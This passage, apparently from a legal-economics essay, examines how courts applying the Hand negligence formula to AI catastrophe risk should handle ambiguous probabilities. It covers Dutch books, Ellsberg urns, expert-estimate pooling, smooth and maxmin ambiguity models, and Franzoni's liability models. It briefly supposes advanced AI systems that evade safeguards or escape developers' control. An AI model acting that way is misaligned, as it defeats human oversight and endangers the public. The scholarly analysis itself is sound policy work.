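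But a choice shows only which side of a threshold someone's probability is on. A court that excuses the developer for leaving out the $1 million safeguard acts as if P were no higher than the break-even figure of one in 100,000, which fits a P of one in a million but also a P of zero. Some people's choices don't fit any probability, such as those of Ellsberg's players, who prefer the known urn whichever color wins. Friedman's claim therefore doesn't describe everyone, and it needs a separate argument to work as advice.

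Critics also doubt that the numbers would mean much. The social theorist Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins answers that officials, unlike someone surprised by a trick question, can study the known biases in human judgment and revise their estimates as they learn more, and that the rules of thumb that might replace the estimates suffer from the same biases.

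Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) extend the objection in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* They imagine a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites," two words the listener doesn't know, and ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. The listener might treat true and false as equally likely and answer 50%. But the two classes could be related in at least four ways, and giving each an equal chance makes the answer 25%. Savage's axioms permit either answer, or any other. They would also permit someone to be certain that smoking is harmless and to ignore all evidence to the contrary. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the axioms only make beliefs consistent with one another, and that a rational belief also needs support from evidence.

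Their practical example is a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows how many of either. They think it would be irrational for the official to make up a probability and act on it. They suggest following a default, such as established medical practice, or preparing for the worst case, though they admit that neither is perfectly rational. Phillips-Robins could fairly answer that following a default also means acting as if the probability were on one side of the break-even point. But the official would still have to explain the decision to bereaved parents, and an invented probability would not explain it well.

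### The Dutch book

Supporters of single probabilities argue that anyone who does without them can end up with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however events turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the following example.

1. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price they consider fair for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens.
2. The person has a degree of belief of 0.51 that an event will happen and 0.51 that it won't.
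3. A bookmaker sells them a bet on each for 51 cents, or $1.02 in total.
4. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the person receives $1 and has lost 2 cents.

If the two prices add up to less than $1, the bookmaker buys the bets instead of selling them. Suppose one of Ellsberg's players thinks 45 cents is a fair price for a bet on black from the unknown urn, and also for a bet on red. The bookmaker buys both for 90 cents, and the player must pay out $1 whichever color comes up, losing 10 cents. The player avoids a sure loss only if the prices add up to exactly $1. Similar sets of bets guarantee a loss for anyone whose prices violate the other rules of probability.

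The argument depends on the player's willingness to buy or sell at the same price. An ambiguity-averse player might buy either bet for 45 cents but refuse to sell one for less than 55. The bookmaker would have to pay $1.10 for the pair or sell it for 90 cents, and would lose money either way. Phillips-Robins concedes that many commentators find it far-fetched that a rational person will always take one side of a bet, but answers that policymakers, unlike gamblers, cannot walk away. If they choose wrongly, society will be worse off.

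This is true, but it isn't a Dutch book. The victim of a Dutch book loses in every case, whereas an agency that must choose one policy only risks choosing badly. The agency can also choose without using any probabilities, by always picking the policy with the best worst case.

Weisbach describes a pair of bets that fits the argument more closely. A coin may be weighted, and people know only that its chance of landing heads is between 40% and 60%. One bet pays $110 on heads, the other pays $110 on tails, and each costs $50. A player who follows maxmin expected utility rates each option by its lowest expected value over all the probabilities considered credible. If the chance of heads is 40%, the bet on heads returns $44 on average, a loss of $6. The bet on tails has the same average loss if the chance of heads is 60%. The player therefore refuses both, but buying both on the same toss would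 have cost $100 and returned $110 for certain.

The same player would accept the two bets as a package, since the worst result is then a gain of $10. The player misses this gain only by judging the bets one at a time. Courts and agencies usually have to judge cases one at a time, because the cases arrive separately and involve different people.

### Unwanted information and sunk costs

Ellsberg saw support for ambiguity aversion in the fact that thoughtful people kept their choices after reflection. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that these people had not reflected enough. When a decision has several stages, ambiguity aversion can lead someone to refuse free information or to let money already spent affect what they do next. Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought a rational person would be embarrassed to do either.

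Both of their examples use Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, and the versions here keep its colors and $100 prize. A player who follows maxmin expected utility prefers "red or black," which has a known 2/3 chance of winning, to "yellow or black," whose chance could be as low as 1/3. Now suppose that before the player chooses a bet, someone will draw the ball and tell the player for free whether it is black.

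If the ball is black, both bets win and the choice doesn't matter. If it is not black, the player is choosing between yellow and red. There are 30 yellow balls and between 0 and 60 red ones, so the chance of yellow is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. Yellow has the better worst case, so the player will choose "yellow or black."

The player can foresee this before hearing anything. If they accept the information, they will end up with "yellow or black," worth $33 in the worst case, but if they decline it, they will keep "red or black," worth $67. The player therefore declines, and would pay up to $33 not to be told. Someone with a single probability for each color would never do this, because the plan they made beforehand would still look best to them after they heard the news.

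A player could avoid the problem by always sticking to the original plan, but then the player's bet can depend on money already spent. Suppose black wins only if the player first pays $30. The player then learns whether the ball is black and, if it isn't, bets on yellow or red. Paying the fee and planning to bet on red gives a 2/3 chance of $100, worth $37 after the fee. The best plan without paying is to bet on yellow, which is worth $33. So the player pays and bets on red. If the fee were $40, the player would not pay and would bet on yellow.

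By the time the player chooses between yellow and red, the fee can no longer make a difference. Whether or not the player paid it, the ball is not black, and the urn and the prize are the same. Yet a player who paid the fee chooses red, while one who did not chooses yellow. The player who paid must also adjust their beliefs to find red acceptable. Under one rule proposed by theorists, they disregard every possible urn with fewer than 15 red balls, even though nothing they have learned rules those urns out. This raises the worst case for red to the worst case for yellow.

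The journal published replies alongside Al-Najjar and Weinstein's article. One of them, Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the results but denies that they are embarrassing. A theory cannot simultaneously allow every attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what can still happen, and have people carry out their plans. The player who refuses information has given up the last of these, and would gladly hear the information if they could first bind themselves to "red or black." Siniscalchi compares this player to a smoker who flushes away a pack of cigarettes because they know they will want one later.

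Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison, arguing that a craving for cigarettes has a physical cause, whereas an attitude to ambiguity is a way of thinking that a person can change once they see its consequences. Siniscalchi doesn't think anyone can make that distinction objectively, and adds that the player has already had a chance to reconsider and has kept their preferences.

Siniscalchi is less comfortable with the player who sticks to the plan. If players do this, two people who know exactly the same things about a ball would see different amounts of ambiguity in it, depending on what they would have won if it had been black. The fee doesn't cause this, since the same thing happens if black wins free of charge for one player and never wins for another. Siniscalchi considers it a serious drawback of keeping to plans. Other theorists avoid the conflict by ruling out some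 attitudes to ambiguity from the start.

These defenses suit a gambler better than a public body. A gambler who refuses information risks only their own money, but an agency that turned down a free safety study because it expected to misuse the results would leave other people exposed to the danger. In *A Bayesian Framework for the Precautionary Principle*, Al-Najjar (2015) concludes that a rational policy process must be Bayesian, meaning that it starts from one set of probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. Otherwise, policies may depend on sunk costs, or policymakers may suppress free information.

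### Deciding for other people

Weisbach asks whether people should want the officials who act for them to be ambiguity averse, even if the aversion is reasonable for individuals. Al-Najjar answers that people should not want those they hire to repeat their mistakes. This argument holds only if ambiguity aversion is a mistake. If it is a taste, as Siniscalchi believes, officials might have to respect it, just as they respect people's dislike of risk.

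Another argument against ambiguity aversion is that officials decide many cases. In the railway example, the engineers' best guess is that the spark arresters cost $5,000 a year more than they are worth. If an agency required them on 1,000 such railways anyway to avoid the ambiguity, they would cost $5 million a year more than the agency expected them to save. The arresters would work better than expected on some railways and worse on others, but if the best guesses were right on average, these errors would largely cancel out and a loss of about $5 million a year would be almost certain.

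The errors cancel only if they are independent. Weisbach summarizes another of Al-Najjar's examples, in which they are not. A player draws twice from one of Ellsberg's two urns, putting the first ball back before the second draw. With the known urn, the chance of two black balls is 1/4, the chance of two reds is 1/4, and the chance of one of each is 1/2. With the unknown urn, if every mix is equally likely, each of these results has a chance of about 1/3. The average number of black balls is the same for both urns, but two balls of the same color are more likely with the unknown urn because both draws depend on the same unknown mix.

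Anyone who dislikes risk would therefore prefer the known urn for repeated draws, even with no aversion to ambiguity. Al-Najjar suggests that people bring this sensible habit to Ellsberg's single draw, where it doesn't apply. The example also limits the argument from many cases. If all 1,000 railways install the same untried arrester and it doesn't work, it will fail on every line. AI cases are likely to have this problem, because their estimates all depend on the same open question, such as whether developers can keep control of advanced systems.

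Repeating a choice can also be a reason to prefer the ambiguous option. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser, whose work Weisbach also summarizes, compare a drug known to work half the time with one whose success rate is unknown. Suppose that a patient needs two doses and that every success rate for the unknown drug is equally likely. The first dose of the unknown drug has a 1/2 chance of working. If it works, the chance that the second will too rises to 2/3, so the patient continues. If it fails, the patient switches to the known drug. Averaged over both cases, the second dose has a 7/12 chance of working, compared with 1/2 for a patient who takes the known drug both times. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the US Food and Drug Administration is too reluctant to approve drugs with uncertain harms, partly because it neglects this opportunity to learn.

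These benefits disappear when a catastrophe can happen only once. If it kills everyone, no later case can make up for the loss, and nobody is left to learn from it. An agency that handles many such dangers, from pandemics to asteroids, can reasonably expect its errors to balance across disasters that society would survive. These include the $100 billion losses that a court might one day have to consider. Errors about extinction don't balance in this way, because money saved on the other dangers would be worthless if everyone died.

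The argument from consistency still holds, since Savage's axioms apply to a single choice as much as to a thousand. It also allows for caution, and Al-Najjar calls it a misconception that precaution needs a special rule for ambiguity. Someone with a single probability can spend heavily to prevent extinction because the loss would be so great, but they won't spend more merely because the probability is hard to know.

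If the potential loss is large enough, however, this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, the break-even probability for a $1 million safeguard is one in 600 million, and an expert who thought the safeguard had any real chance of helping would probably put P above that. Phillips-Robins, who calls this problem "fanaticism," recommends starting from what similar measures have achieved and giving little weight to an estimate that is both enormous and uncertain. An estimate that a policy will save billions of lives suggests a mistake in the analysis, whereas an estimate of ten may be plausible. Agencies should therefore also be able to defend such a policy without relying on the numbers. This advice is sensible, but it means the best estimate alone no longer settles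 decisions about the dangers for which people disagree most about that estimate.

### Combining the experts' estimates

A court that wants one number from several experts has to pool their estimates, and there are four common ways to do this. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the estimates that n experts give for the same P.

- The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The geometric mean of the probabilities is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).
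- The geometric mean of the odds first turns each probability into odds, p / (1 − p). If O is the geometric mean of those odds, the pooled probability is O / (1 + O).
- The median is the middle estimate when they are in order, or the average of the middle two if n is even.

Suppose five experts put P at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The table shows the pooled figure and how it changes when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

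| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2.22% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Highest is 50%, not 10% | 10.22% | 0.14% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| Lowest is one in a billion, not 0.001% | 2.22% | 0.016% | 0.016% | 0.10% |

The arithmetic mean is 22 times higher than the others because the highest estimate contributes 10 of the 11.111 percentage points in the total. If the other four experts all said zero, the mean would still be 2%. It can never be lower than the highest estimate divided by the number of experts. When estimates span several orders of magnitude, the arithmetic mean mostly reflects the highest estimate and the number of experts.

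There is still a good argument for using the arithmetic mean as the single best estimate. Suppose the court believes that one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. Each then has a 1/5 chance of being right, so the overall probability of the harm is the mean of their estimates, and using that figure gives the correct expected loss. A court that used 0.1% instead would be ignoring a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 10%, which accounts for most of the expected harm.

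The danger is that it gives one witness so much influence. An expert more than quadruples the result by saying 50% where a more careful colleague would have said 10%, and in a lawsuit the parties choose their own experts. An expert who gives a low estimate can barely pull the figure back down.

The geometric means treat an estimate that is ten times too high and one that is ten times too low as equally large errors. This makes sense if the experts are all trying to measure the same quantity and tend to be wrong by some factor, as they might be after multiplying several uncertain steps. But these methods give too much influence to anyone who is very confident that there is no danger. In the table, one such expert cuts the result by a factor of six, and an expert who said zero would make the result zero whatever the others thought.

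Averaging the probabilities geometrically can also give inconsistent results. Suppose one expert gives a harm a 1% chance and another gives it 81%. The geometric mean is 9%. Their chances that the harm will not happen are 99% and 19%, which have a geometric mean of 43%. The two pooled figures add up to only 52%, so a court that used them as betting prices would be open to a Dutch book. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead removes the inconsistency, giving 17% for the harm and 83% against it.

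The geometric mean of the experts' odds also comes out the same whether the court averages before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose the same two experts learn of a test result that is ten times more likely if the harm is coming than if it is not. Each expert's odds rise tenfold, and so does the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities depends on the order if the court keeps the experts' weights equal. If the court averages first, it gets 41%, which the test result raises to 87%. If the experts update first, they reach 9% and 98%, and the average is only 53%. The two answers agree if the court also gives more weight to the second expert, who had thought such a result much more likely.

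The median is the easiest to explain, and no single extreme witness can move it far. For that reason, the Forecasting Research Institute's medians are a fair guide to what a typical participant thinks. But the median does not reflect how high the high estimates are, even when they account for most of the expected loss. It is also unstable when experts fall into two camps, as in the 2023 project. With 11 people on each side, the median lies between the camps, and one or two more skeptics would pull it down into the skeptics' range.

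The choice of method can therefore decide a case. The two camps' final medians in 2023 were 0.12% and 20%. Their arithmetic mean is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%. A court whose break-even probability lay between 1.7% and 10.1% would find a breach if it used the arithmetic mean but not if it used the geometric mean, even if everyone agreed about B, L and what each expert had said.

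The arithmetic mean is the best-justified choice for a court that wants the expected loss, but the court need not weight every expert equally. In the five-expert example, reducing the weight on the 10% estimate from 20% to 2%, and sharing the rest equally among the other four, lowers the mean from 2.22% to 0.47%. The court would need evidence to choose one set of weights over another, and the results of the 2022 tournament provide little. With equal weights, the court would not have to rank the experts, but Gilboa and colleagues could object to equal weights for the same reason they objected to saying 50% about cydophines.

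## The case for counting ambiguity as a cost

If two experts both put the chance of a harm at 10%, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is 10%. If one says 0.12% and the other says 20%, the mean is still about 10%, so a court that relies on a single best estimate would treat the two cases alike. Defenders of ambiguity aversion think a court may treat them differently. In the second case nobody knows the chance, and they regard this as an extra burden on whoever might suffer the harm.

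### Preferences that survive reflection

Savage offered his axioms as maxims rather than deriving them from logic, and he asked readers to consider whether they wanted to follow them. Ellsberg found that some thoughtful people did not want to.

Ellsberg called their behavior "deliberate and orderly." They acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied, though they did not expect the worst. A player might guess that the unknown urn holds 50 black balls but bet as though it held 45, and do the same for red. This explains why the player prefers the known urn whichever color wins.

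### When two models disagree

The legal scholar Daniel Farber accepts that ambiguity aversion may be irrational in a laboratory experiment like Ellsberg's, where people know everything the urn can contain, but argues in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) that it can be much more reasonable in practice. If regulators have two models of a danger with completely different implications, they probably don't understand the danger, and the truth may differ from both models. Similarly, an urn outside the laboratory might also contain green balls, or the person running the game might not pay.

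Farber compares this to dealing with foreign leaders. A government can plan for a leader who is known to be capricious, but planning is much harder when it has no idea who will be leading the other country on any given day. It can reasonably want to avoid that situation.

If Farber is right, the gap between 0.12% and 20% in the 2023 project on AI is a reason to doubt both groups, and a figure in between is not necessarily closer to the truth.

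But an official who doubts both models still doesn't know which way they are wrong. The green balls might win a prize too. Farber's argument supports preferring options whose results people can foresee, which can count against a precaution if it is the less familiar option.

It also leaves open how much to give up for predictability. Farber quotes the climate economist William Nordhaus, who compares each year's carbon emissions to a spin of a roulette wheel. Nordhaus wants climate policy to include an insurance premium against tipping points, including undiscovered ones, but admits that the right size for the premium is hard to determine.

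### The smooth model

One way to calculate such a premium comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. Their model works out how good an option would be under each set of probabilities that might be correct, and then combines the results in a way that penalizes variation among them. The value of an option f is

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[ u(f) ] ) ].

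E stands for an average, and the formula works from the inside out:

- u is the utility of each outcome. Its shape reflects the person's attitude to risk.
- π is one candidate set of probabilities, such as one expert's. E_π[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if that candidate is correct.
- φ turns each expected utility into a score. Its shape reflects the person's attitude to ambiguity.
- μ is the weight the person puts on each candidate, and E_μ is the average score with those weights.

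If φ is a straight line, only the average expected utility matters, and the person behaves as if they had a single probability for each outcome. If φ curves so that a drop in expected utility lowers the score more than an equal rise raises it, the person is ambiguity averse.

Suppose a player can win $10 by drawing a black ball and thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 black balls. To leave risk aversion out, let utility equal dollars. The bet is then worth $2.50 on average if the urn holds 25 black balls and $7.50 if it holds 75. A bet on the known urn is worth $5.

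One form of φ that Klibanoff and colleagues derive is equivalent to φ(x) = −e^(−kx), where a higher k means more aversion to ambiguity. If k is 1, the two scores are −0.0821 and −0.0006, and their average is −0.0413. A guaranteed $3.19 has the same score, so the bet on the unknown urn is worth $3.19 to this player. A bet on red from that urn is worth the same, so the player prefers the known urn for both colors, as many people do. The table shows how the value changes with k.

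| Ambiguity aversion (k) | Value of a bet on the unknown urn |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | $5.00 |
| 0.1 | $4.69 |
| 1 | $3.19 |
| 10 | $2.57 |
| Approaching infinity | $2.50 |

The player uses the best estimate at the top of the table and considers only the worse mix at the bottom. The bottom case is maxmin expected utility, which is therefore an extreme case of the smooth model.

Someone who accepts Savage's axioms would say that equal weights on 25% and 75% give this player a single probability of black, 50%, so the two urns should be worth the same. Klibanoff and colleagues answer with the example of a person who guesses that a certain expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. That guess rests on much less information than a 20% chance in a fair lottery, so the person may want to be more careful when relying on it.

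The model also separates what people know from how they feel about not knowing more. Under maxmin, a wide range of probabilities could mean that the evidence is poor or that the person choosing the range is cautious. In the smooth model, the evidence determines the candidate probabilities and their weights, and φ represents how cautious the person is. A court could hear experts on the evidence and let a legislature set φ for every case. The economist Larry Epstein challenged the model in 2010 with thought experiments like Ellsberg's. Its creators replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that these experiments don't undermine the separation.

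The weights are harder to defend. Farber points out that people may be unable to put numbers on rival sets of probabilities, and that the model fits best when they know all the possible models and are unsure only which is correct. To apply it to the 2023 estimates, a court would have to decide how much weight to give each group. Equal weights give an average of about 10%, but a 5% weight on the concerned group gives about 1.1%, before the court adds anything for ambiguity. Pooling requires the same decision. Both groups may also be wrong, as Farber's argument suggests, in which case no weights on their estimates will give the right answer.

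### Defendants who face one trial

Ambiguity aversion can put someone at a disadvantage when they bargain with a party that doesn't share it. Segal and Stein (2006) argue in *Ambiguity Aversion and the Criminal Process* that this happens in plea bargaining.

The prosecution brings many cases and cares about its overall conviction rate, so it can rely on a rough average. The defendant has only one trial, which the average may not describe. Segal and Stein consider it rational for the defendant to respond by treating a conviction as more likely.

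Suppose a conviction would mean ten years in prison, and juries convict in 60% of similar cases. The average sentence from going to trial is then six years. A defendant who acts as though the chance of conviction were 75% would accept up to seven and a half years to avoid trial. The prosecution can therefore demand seven years, one more than the trial average. An innocent defendant who cannot predict the jury faces the same pressure.

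Segal and Stein conclude that this imbalance undermines criminal justice and propose a legal reform to correct it. If they are right about the imbalance, a reform could help by making each defendant's own chances easier to predict, or by preventing prosecutors from demanding more than trials would yield on average.

Uzi Segal soon co-wrote a paper on an important exception. *The Ambiguous Nature of Ambiguity and Crime Control* (Horovitz and Segal 2007) cites experiments in which people avoided ambiguity about unlikely losses but preferred it for likely ones. Conviction is a likely loss for someone already charged, since about 89% of defendants in US district courts in 2003 were convicted. If defendants are like the people in those experiments, ambiguity would make a trial more attractive to them, and the prosecution would have to offer better plea terms. But the 89% includes defendants who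 pleaded guilty, so it doesn't measure the chance of losing at trial. Where that chance is low, Segal and Stein's argument still applies.

Horovitz and Segal recommend using ambiguity to deter crime. Most offenders are unlikely to be caught, so the police can discourage them by keeping the chance of detection unclear. The Israeli police, for example, put up 100 dummy camera boxes to deter driving offenses. The boxes deter ambiguity-averse drivers because not knowing the odds of being caught is a cost to them. Conviction after a charge is likely, so the state should keep that chance clear. Public trials with detailed rules help to do this.

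### Ambiguity as a loss to victims

Someone who lives beside a dangerous factory is in a similar position to Segal and Stein's defendant, because an average over many factories doesn't help them if this one causes an injury. The economist Luigi Franzoni treats the ambiguity that such people face as part of the cost of accidents. The model in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity* (Franzoni 2015) simplifies the smooth model and works best for small losses.

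In this model, a potential injurer chooses how much to spend on care, and the victim has beliefs about how likely the harm is at each level of care. The victim would pay something beyond the expected loss to be rid of the uncertainty. For a victim who bears the whole loss h, this uncertainty premium is

½ρ × p(1 − p) × h² + ½θ × σ² × h².

In the first term, which represents risk, p is the average of the probabilities the victim considers possible, and ρ measures the victim's aversion to risk. In the second term, which represents ambiguity, σ² is the variance of those probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, and θ measures the victim's aversion to ambiguity. If the victim knows the probability, σ² is zero and only the first term remains.

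In Franzoni's model, due care is the level at which spending one more dollar on care would reduce the sum of the expected loss and the victim's premium by one dollar. Under the Hand formula modified in this way, omitting a precaution is a breach when B is less than P times L plus the reduction in the premium that the precaution would have produced. If the precaution would have raised the premium, the court subtracts the increase instead.

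Two versions of the railway case show the difference. In both, spark arresters cost $35,000 a year and a fire costs $200,000. For simplicity, the neighbors are represented by one risk-neutral person with a θ of 0.00003, and where there are two possible probabilities of a fire, each is equally likely to be the correct one.

| | Untried arresters, known danger | Proven arresters, uncertain danger |
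|---|---|---|
| Chance of fire without arresters | 50% | 40% or 60% |
| Chance of fire with arresters | 25% or 45% | 35% |
| Reduction in expected loss | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Ambiguity premium without arresters | $0 | $6,000 |
| Ambiguity premium with arresters | $6,000 | $0 |
| Total value of arresters | $24,000 | $36,000 |

The arresters reduce the average chance of a fire by 15 percentage points in both cases, so there is no breach in either under the ordinary Hand formula. When the arresters are untried, installing them exchanges a known danger to the neighbors for an unknown one, so counting ambiguity weakens the case for installing them. When the arresters are proven and the danger is uncertain, installing them removes $6,000 worth of ambiguity, and counting that amount makes leaving them out a breach. A court that added $6,000 to P times L whenever P was unknown would wrongly find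 a breach in the first case.

Franzoni's main result for negligence is that the standard of due care rises with victims' ambiguity aversion only if care narrows the spread of the probabilities they consider possible. In the published article, *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty* (2017), the condition is that the safest measures must also be the most reliable.

A precaution can widen the spread at first and then narrow it as the precaution becomes stricter. Franzoni's example is a chemical for which two equally plausible theories predict different safe levels of exposure. If a factory cuts exposure a little, the chemical may become safe under one theory but remain dangerous under the other, so the ambiguity is large. If the factory cuts exposure below both levels, the chemical is safe under both theories and the ambiguity disappears. Banning the chemical would also remove the ambiguity,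 and Franzoni notes that when the only choice is to allow or prohibit it, uncertainty aversion shifts the balance slightly toward prohibition.

The effect on AI safeguards would also depend on how they work. Suppose a safeguard would halve the danger whichever group in the 2023 project was right. The estimates of 0.12% and 20% would fall to 0.06% and 10%, which would reduce the ambiguity, so victims' aversion to ambiguity would strengthen the case for the safeguard. But a safeguard that works only on systems too weak to evade it might remove nearly all of the 0.12% risk if the skeptics are right about AI, and none of the 20% risk if the concerned group is right. It would lower the average estimate without reducing the ambiguity.

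### Which side should bear the uncertainty

An injurer that takes due care pays nothing under a negligence rule, so the victim bears the loss and all the uncertainty. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for the harm even if it took due care. Franzoni finds that strict liability does better if the injurer minds uncertainty no more than the victim does, either because it is less averse to risk and ambiguity or because it has more precise estimates of the danger. A large manufacturer often fits this description, since it may know its product well and find insurance more easily. Franzoni therefore concludes that the model gives some support to the strict liability that already applies to many product and environmental harms.

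Even then, the best damages are less than the full loss, because the uncertainty premium grows with the square of the loss a party bears. If the injurer pays 90% of the loss instead of 100%, its premium falls by 19%, while the victim's premium is only 1% of what it would be if the victim bore the whole loss. Negligence cannot split the loss this way, which gives strict liability a small advantage when the two sides are equally averse to uncertainty.

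The square also explains why negligence can be better when there are many victims. If 1,000 people each bear a thousandth of a loss, their premiums add up to a thousandth of what one equally averse person would need for the whole loss. *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015), which presents an earlier version of the model, adds that this advantage depends on whether the harms tend to happen together. A mouse in one soda bottle doesn't make a mouse in the next any more likely, so a company with many customers can predict its total bill fairly well, and strict liability suits such cases. A flaw in a car's design affects every car, so the company may face either no claims or thousands. Franzoni recommends negligence for harms of this kind, and observes that courts in the United States and Europe already treat design defects roughly this way.

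An AI disaster that harmed many people at once would be classed with design defects. Under a model that counts the ambiguity victims face as a real cost, those victims would therefore receive no compensation whenever the developer had taken due care.

There are good reasons not to extend the model that far. It assumes that the injurer can always pay, whereas a disaster could cost more than a developer is worth. The formula also gives implausible results for large losses. Franzoni cites car insurance estimates of households' ρ between 0.002 and 0.008. At 0.002, someone with a 10% chance of losing $1,000 would pay a risk premium of $90 on top of the expected loss of $100, which is believable. For a 10% chance of losing $200,000, the formula gives a premium of $3.6 million, 18 times the most the person could lose.

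The two sides may also disagree about the average probability of harm, a possibility the 2015 model excludes. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2024) finds that negligence is best when the injurer thinks harm is more likely than the victim does, and that strict liability with damages above the full loss is best when the injurer thinks it is less likely. Each rule places the loss on the side that thinks it less likely. The LEAP panel's experts thought the smaller kind of AI disaster was much more likely than the public did. If developers agree with the experts, Franzoni's result also favors negligence.

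### Paying for the public's unease

A railway might object that it is not responsible for how its neighbors feel about unknown odds. It pays for the fires it carelessly causes, and on this view it should not also have to spend money to reassure people about fires that may never happen.

Franzoni answers that the cost remains even when courts ignore it, because whoever bears the loss also bears the uncertainty about it. A court that leaves ambiguity out of the calculation makes the victims bear all of it. In a later paper, Franzoni notes that insurance often carries markups of 30% to 40% and argues that courts should judge a precaution partly by its value as insurance to the people it protects. People willingly pay more than their expected loss for insurance to avoid uncertainty, so it is hard to see why courts should give no weight to the same protection when it comes from a spark arrester.

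The model also counts the injurer's unease about uncertainty, which is why damages under strict liability are below the full loss. Anyone who excludes the public's unease would have to exclude the injurer's as well, and the case for reducing damages would disappear.

The 2015 model also does not make a defendant pay for exaggerated fears. It assumes that victims' beliefs are correct on average, so the premium covers only the spread around that average. That is reasonable for a railway with decades of records, but nobody can check it for an AI catastrophe. The public's estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament also depended heavily on how the question was worded. A court could not tell how much of the public's fear was a reasonable response to ambiguity and how much was a mistake about the odds.

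The size of the premium is also difficult to justify. Franzoni concedes that the effect of uncertainty on people's welfare is hard to assess and that individuals respond to it differently. In the case of the proven arresters, the railway is in breach if the court sets θ at 0.00003 but not if it sets θ at 0.00002, and the railway could not have known in advance which figure the court would choose.

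## The case for guarding against the worst case

A court that adds a premium for ambiguity has to decide how large the premium should be, and evidence about the danger cannot settle that. Officials who prepare for the worst case avoid this problem because they don't have to weight the rival estimates or measure how much people dislike uncertainty. But legal writers use "worst case" for both the worst possible outcome and the worst credible estimate of the odds, and the two can lead to opposite decisions.

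### Maximin and maxmin expected utility

Under maximin, a person compares the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Probabilities play no part. Maxmin expected utility does use probabilities, but more than one set of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give the value of an option f as

V(f) = min_{P ∈ C} E_P[ u(f) ].

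- C is the collection of probabilities that the person considers credible, and P is one member of it.
- u is the utility of each outcome, and E_P[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if P is correct.
- min is the lowest of these expected utilities.

Weisbach's bet on a weighted coin cost $50 and returned $110 on heads, and the lowest credible chance of heads was 40%. If utility equals dollars, the bet's value under the formula is 0.4 × $110 − $50, or −$6, which is why the player refused it. A player who follows maximin also refuses, but does so because the coin might land tails and lose them $50.

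If the price falls to $40, the worst expected profit rises to $4, and a player who follows maxmin expected utility accepts. A player who follows maximin still refuses, because they would lose $40 on tails. They would refuse at any price above zero, even if they knew the coin landed heads 99% of the time.

The two rules agree when C contains every possible probability, because one of those probabilities makes the worst outcome certain. If C contains only one probability, maxmin expected utility is the same as ordinary expected utility.

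Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that a player facing Ellsberg's unknown urn knows too little to settle on one probability, so the player considers several and judges each bet by the least favorable. To derive this rule, they weaken the axiom that Ellsberg's players break. In the standard theory, someone who prefers one bet to another must still prefer it after mixing each bet with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure prize, because mixing in an uncertain option can cancel out some of the ambiguity.

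They add an axiom for this kind of hedging, under which a person who is indifferent between two bets must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. If a player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from the unknown urn, the chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains, so an ambiguity-averse player is glad to toss the coin. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who obeys these two axioms and a few more conventional ones chooses as if using the formula.

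The difference between the rules matters most for precautions that reduce a danger without removing it. In the railway case, spark arresters cost $35,000 a year, a fire costs $200,000, and the arresters cannot stop every fire. The worst outcome is therefore a fire either way, costing the railway $200,000 without arresters and $235,000 with them. Under maximin, the railway should leave the arresters out, however unlikely they make a fire.

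Under maxmin expected utility, the answer depends on what is unknown. The table uses both versions of the case from the discussion of Franzoni's model, with ranges instead of pairs of probabilities.

| | Untried arresters, known danger | Proven arresters, uncertain danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fire without arresters | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Chance of fire with arresters | 25% to 45% | 35% |
| Worst expected cost without arresters | $100,000 | $120,000 |
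| Worst expected cost with arresters, including their price | $125,000 | $105,000 |
| Choice under maxmin expected utility | Leave them out | Install them |
| Choice under maximin | Leave them out | Leave them out |

In both versions P lies between 5 and 25 percentage points. To guard against the worst case, a court might put 25 points into the Hand formula, which would make the arresters worth $50,000 and the railway's failure to install them a breach. Under maxmin expected utility, this is right when the danger is uncertain but wrong when the arresters are untried. A high P would then mean that the arresters work well, whereas the worst credible case for installing them is that they hardly work at all. As in Franzoni's model, ambiguity about the danger favors a precaution, while ambiguity about how well the precaution works counts against it.

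### Rawls, Gardiner and Elster

The best-known philosophical defense of maximin comes from John Rawls, whose theory of justice imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls did not recommend the rule for general use. He called it "a maxim, a rule of thumb" for special circumstances, which the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein sets out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024):

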